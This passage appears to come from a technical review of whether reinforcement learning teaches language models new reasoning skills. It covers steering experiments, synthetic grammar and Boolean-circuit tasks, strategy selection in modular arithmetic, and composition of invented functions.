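The matrix A and the vector b depend on the state, and a table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. Harrasse and colleagues fitted this description separately to four base models and their reasoning versions. Three of the reasoning versions were distilled from R1, and the fourth was QwQ-32B. In all four pairs, the reasoning model's transitions were further from a random choice of next state than the base model's.

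To test whether these patterns affect accuracy, the researchers copied them into two of the base models. Every 20 tokens, they matched the base model's activations to the nearest state of the distilled model, looked up the state that usually follows and pushed the activations towards it. They tested each base model on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and again allowed eight attempts per problem.

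| Base model | Test | Problems | Solved after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% |
| | MATH500 | 49 | 24% |
| | SVAMP (simple word problems) | 27 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% |
| | MATH500 | 50 | 33% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% |

Harrasse and colleagues' unsteered score is zero only because they selected problems the model had failed eight times. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and a 57% chance of solving it at least once in another eight attempts. Some of the apparent gain would therefore occur without steering. This concern is serious because Du and colleagues found that, with more tries, the same Qwen model could solve GSM8K problems it had first got wrong.

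Harrasse and colleagues changed the activations at the last layer, which also limits what their experiment can show. A change there affects only the choice of the next token, as with the vector that promoted "To". The base model may have benefited from an occasional different word rather than a transplanted pattern of reasoning. Eight fresh attempts by the unsteered model would show how much of the gain comes from resampling, and random changes of the same size would show whether the distilled model's patterns matter.

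## Experiments that control what the model knew beforehand

Steering experiments suggest that base models already have much of what RL brings out, but nobody outside the companies that built these models knows what their pretraining text contained. A method that seems to appear during RL may have been in that text many times. To rule this out, some researchers pretrain a small model on text they generated themselves, and others teach a public model invented rules it can't have seen. In these experiments, RL can enable a model to solve problems it had failed to solve in 1,000 attempts. It does so by joining or shortening steps the model already knows, and it has had little success when a problem needs a different kind of method.

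### Rewriting strings of letters

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pretrained a 12-layer transformer on an artificial grammar. Its rules expand a letter into a string of two to six letters, or contract such a string back into the letter. With the rules a → qs, q → nd and s → iq, for example, three contractions turn "ndiq" into "a":

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

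The pretraining text consisted of random sequences of expansions and contractions, with one rewrite per step and no goal to reach.

In RL, the model was given a string made by expanding a letter several times, and had to reduce it to that letter again. The difficulty depended on the limit of 256 tokens per solution. On the easiest level, the model had room to write out every contraction, but on the harder levels it had to take shortcuts. A macro contraction combines consecutive steps, such as qiq → a, which skips the intermediate word "qs". A parallel contraction does two independent steps at once, such as ndiq → qs.

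On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 samples each. After GRPO, it solved problems on both levels within 16 samples. The test had only 16 problems per level, so the pretrained model might still solve up to about 17% of such problems in 1,024 tries. If the researchers sampled only from the five most likely tokens during testing, as they did in training, some solutions were impossible to reach with any number of samples. Even so, this result is much stronger evidence of a new capability than studies of public models provide, because the pretraining text contained no shortcuts.

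During RL, the model first became more reliable at single contractions, then began to combine them into valid shortcuts (macro and parallel contractions). Later in training, it reused the same shortcuts across problems and settled on a stable set.

RFT improved sooner than GRPO but then levelled off, although both used the same problems, number of samples and KL penalty, and RFT kept sampling from the current model. Chaudhry's comparison had left open whether RFT would catch up with GRPO if it resampled throughout training, and here it did not. The model trained with RFT tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the grammar. The checker tested only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid rewrite could still earn the reward, and RFT then trained the model to repeat that rewrite.

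### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how often contractions appeared in the pretraining text. At each step, their generator listed all possible rewrites and picked one, giving contractions extra weight. With three possible expansions and one possible contraction, it picks the contraction 25% of the time at a weight of 1 and 57% of the time at a weight of 4. A higher weight gives the model more contractions to learn from and longer unbroken runs of them.

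After pretraining with a low weight, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. With higher weights, valid shortcuts appeared earlier and more often. To test whether the number of contractions or the length of the runs mattered, the researchers made a third kind of text with about as many contractions as the text with a weight of 2, but more scattered. A model pretrained on this text behaved much like one pretrained with a weight of 1, so the length of the runs mattered more than the number of contractions.

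Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining has to organise single steps into procedures, which RL can then compress. A simpler explanation may be that a model trained on long runs of contractions is more likely to reach the final letter by itself, so it earns more rewards early in RL. Comparing models that solve the same number of the easiest problems before RL would distinguish between the two explanations.

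### Boolean circuits in a larger model

A shortcut in the grammar is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised it. To test whether RL can teach a reusable operation, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are chains of logic gates that work with the values true (1) and false (0). One gate is exclusive or, written ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Suppose the first gate computes B ⊕ B, and the second combines A with the result. One gate at a time, the solution is

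first gate = B ⊕ B = 0

second gate = A ⊕ 0 = A

The shortcut goes directly from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens so that the model could not apply what it had read about logic. They used SFT to teach it what the tokens meant and how to eliminate one gate at a time. They then ran RL (GRPO) with a limit of 128 tokens. The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 samples. After RL, the model used 16 samples and solved 27 of 40 circuits that required it to save one line, 20 that required two, 6 that required three and 4 that required four. Every step in these solutions was valid.

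The table shows how often the RL model used four shortcuts correctly on test circuits where they applied. X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had learned operations rather than particular strings. It also extended these operations to a third shortcut that RL had never required. The first three shortcuts all remove a part of the circuit that has a constant value. The model never used the fourth, which works differently, even though it is a textbook rule that was very probably in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data. The meaningless variable names seem to have kept the model from using such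 knowledge directly.

In both tasks, the harder problems need the same single steps as the easy ones, only more of them. The hardest circuits are only four lines too long for the token limit, so the starting model could probably solve many of them if the limit were higher. The model has therefore learned to compress steps it already knew. This changes what it computes, because it has to produce in one step a result that used to take two, without writing down the intermediate value. But this is different from learning to solve a problem that the starting model could not have solved at any length.

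### Choosing and improving a strategy

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman controlled which strategies a model had learned before RL. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around at 11, so 10 + 10 = 9. In each problem, they replaced the numbers with a new set of symbols.

Evaluation problems give a starting number and a list of operations, and ask for the result. Inversion problems give the operations and the result, and ask for the starting number. The researchers used SFT to teach two strategies. Forward reasoning carries out the operations in order, which suits evaluation, but for inversion it requires building an equation in x and solving it. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes each operation, which suits inversion. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to x gives 3, backward reasoning computes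 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

One version of the model was trained only on forward reasoning, one only on backward reasoning, and one on both, with the direction chosen at random for each problem. SFT used problems with two to five operations. The table gives percentage accuracy on problems with six to nine operations, after SFT and after GRPO on either short or long problems.

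| Strategies taught | Test problems | SFT | RL on 2–5 operations | RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |
| | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |

The model that knew both strategies learned to match them to the problems in only about 40 steps of RL, and this produced most of its improvement. RL on short problems was enough for it to learn this. A model that always chose the better strategy, but used it no more accurately than the single-strategy models did after SFT, would score about 39% on inversion and 97% on evaluation. The two-strategy model came close to these scores after RL on short problems.

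Learning to use a strategy more accurately took longer and required harder training problems. RL on long problems raised the backward-only model's accuracy on inversion from 38.9% to 96.0%, while RL on short problems lowered it. After SFT, that model already solved nearly all short inversion problems, so they gave GRPO little training signal.

RL never produced the missing strategy. Models that knew only one strategy stayed at about 11% accuracy on problems unsuited to it, barely above the 9.1% expected from guessing among 11 numbers. At that accuracy, most rewards go to lucky guesses, which makes this an especially hard starting point for RL. Pass@k is also uninformative here, because with so few possible answers, 40 random guesses would include the right one 98% of the time.

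Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that choosing between strategies could explain why some habits, such as backtracking, become more common during RL. When they made 90% of the RL problems evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to about 90%. The model had learned to use forward reasoning where it worked, rather than to favour it in general.

### Learning to combine steps

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They invented 25 functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names. For instance, one function removes repeated letters and another puts marks around each letter. Applying them in that order turns "aab" into "ab" and then "«a»«b»".

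In the first stage, the researchers used RFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. In the second, they gave it only the functions' names and trained it with GRPO or RFT. They then tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
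| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

Only RL on pairs taught the model to handle longer combinations, raising its accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to about 15%. RFT on the same pairs did much worse, even after six rounds. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the RL model as the number of samples grew, as in studies of public models. On problems with five functions, the RL model's lead instead grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024.

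Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught a new skill. However, Llama had surely read a great deal of code with nested function calls, so only the functions themselves were new to it. After the first stage trained it only on single calls, it ignored the nesting more than half the time when given three nested functions. RL on nested pairs eliminated this mistake, and most remaining failures were errors in applying a single function. RL may therefore have restored a general ability that the first stage had suppressed. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that RL may have amplified patterns of composition from pretraining.

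The skill also carried over to a different task. Yuan and colleagues had taught one version of the model both the text functions and the basics of the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. RL on combinations of text functions alone raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35%, compared with about 20% after RL on single functions. A version that received the same RL but no Countdown training failed the puzzles completely. These results could reflect either a general skill of composition or a simpler habit of working through every part of a problem.

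Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained evaluation and inversion problems, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. RL on chains of three to five problems helped only if SFT had included chains of two, even though the model could solve the problems separately.

The choice of training problems may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues started RL on chains of two problems, which the starting model sometimes solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went from single problems to chains of at least three, on which a model that can't yet chain would rarely earn a reward except by luck. They also used a much smaller model. If the choice of problems explains the disagreement, RL on chains of two should have worked for their model without any chained examples in SFT.

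*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gives evidence that learning separate skills first helps. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on separate skills with SFT and then on combinations of them with RL scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test, compared with 10.5% for a model trained directly on combinations with SFT. Part of the first model's lead may come from its extra training on the separate skills rather than from RL.

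### Whether practice on single steps is enough

Yuan and colleagues' model failed to combine functions after RL on single functions, but the models in Wang and colleagues' *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* learned to solve longer problems after RL on single operations. One of that experiment's four invented systems of algebra represents movements along a line, with distances written in a coded base-7 notation. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or BACK(ec).

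In these systems, the model can read each step from the expression, combining the first two terms, then adding the third, and so on. It can fail only by getting a step wrong, so its accuracy on a long problem should be close to the product of its accuracies on the individual steps. Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between that product and the measured accuracy.

Some problems may have counted as newly solved because the models changed how they formatted their answers. The test counted only answers that matched exactly inside a box, and training rewards started near zero and then rose sharply, as they would if the models were learning how to present an answer. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, but this mostly did not happen with the Qwen models.

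In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on single steps often isn't enough to make it much better at sequences of steps. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one, and another copy on sequences of these operations. The copy trained on single operations improved little on sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. The copy trained on sequences improved on them and did about as well as the other copy on single operations.

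The contrast was greatest on tasks where the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. All versions solved nearly all of the single steps, but as problems grew longer, the copy trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero accuracy on the full task. Step accuracy alone would not predict this drop. The full task also required the model to keep track of earlier results and find the right ones again, which practice on isolated steps doesn't teach.

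The structure of a solution also affects how hard it is to learn in Countdown. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that RL taught models balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before deeper, lopsided ones. Models had lasting trouble with expressions whose complicated part is on the right, such as 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)). These may be harder because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the 3 before it has worked out the rest.

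He and colleagues also compared RL with SFT on solutions that a program generated from templates. SFT did well on problems as long as those it was trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where RL did better. Since the templates gave correct solutions for every step, teacher errors can't explain this result.

### Problems just beyond the model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters entirely on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. A problem might ask for the number of animals in a zoo, given how the numbers of each kind are related. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which excluded lucky guesses.

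On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally, RL also raised pass@128. RL on these problems also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The largest improvement in pass@128 was 42%. Gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the range in between the model's "edge of competence".

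A second experiment tested whether RL can carry a skill into a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Pretraining covered problems of every length in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to transfer the skill. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, so the model had a good deal of practice with two-operation problems in that setting before RL.

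They also compared RL with supervised training on worked solutions, using the same compute and problems of 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, mostly supervised training followed by a little RL gave the best pass@1. On longer problems, spending most of the compute on RL worked better, and a combination beat RL alone by 10.8%. The worked solutions came from the program that generated the problems, so they were always correct and as plentiful as needed. This favours supervised training, but RL still did better beyond the trained length, as in He and colleagues' experiment.

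### How these results fit with studies of public models

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides of the debate tested problems of different difficulty. Yue and colleagues, who found no increase in coverage, used standard mathematics tests that base models can largely solve with enough samples. ProRL's clearest gains were on puzzles where its starting model was weak. In the controlled experiments, too, when pretraining covered a type of problem well, RL only made the model more reliable, but on problems slightly beyond those, it let the model solve some that it couldn't before.

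This can't be the whole explanation. Before RL, the model that Yue and colleagues trained had failed on about a third of the training problems in 256 samples, yet RL did not raise its coverage. Those problems may have been too far beyond the model or required knowledge it lacked. Unlike the synthetic problems, a mixed set of competition problems also isn't arranged so that practice on one prepares the model for the next.

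The review *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that RL's success depends on whether a model ever samples a complete solution, but also on which component skills it has and what prevents it from combining them. On this view, two base models with the same accuracy could respond very differently to RL.

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments with known strategies, the model could already reason forwards and backwards, and it learned from RL when to do each. This also agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' steering results for RL.

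### From synthetic tasks to mathematics

Researchers know every step the synthetic tasks require and can teach each one in advance, but in mathematics the steps are often unclear, and finding a useful one can be the main difficulty. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may not reflect real reasoning, where skills are harder to separate. A problem can also be hard without requiring a long chain of operations. For example, an olympiad problem may have a short solution that depends on an unexpected idea.

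*OMEGA* (2025) tested RL on mathematics problems designed to separate these kinds of difficulty. Models trained with RL often reached more than 69% accuracy on single skills, but they rarely solved problems that required two of those skills together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues' results would predict the failure on two-skill problems, because the RL training problems never combined skills.

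*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with combinations. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to simulate bouncing objects, with separate training problems for features such as gravity and moving boxes. The model's success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on unseen pairs of features, but stayed near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as special repeating paths. The models in both studies were small or trained on narrow sets of problems, so these failures don't establish a limit for RL on larger models with more varied training.

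*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training by joining pairs of existing problems, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. Scores also rose for models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The comparison model already solved many of these chains, so the gain is mostly in reliability. The problems also state how their parts fit together, which the solver has to discover in most hard mathematics.
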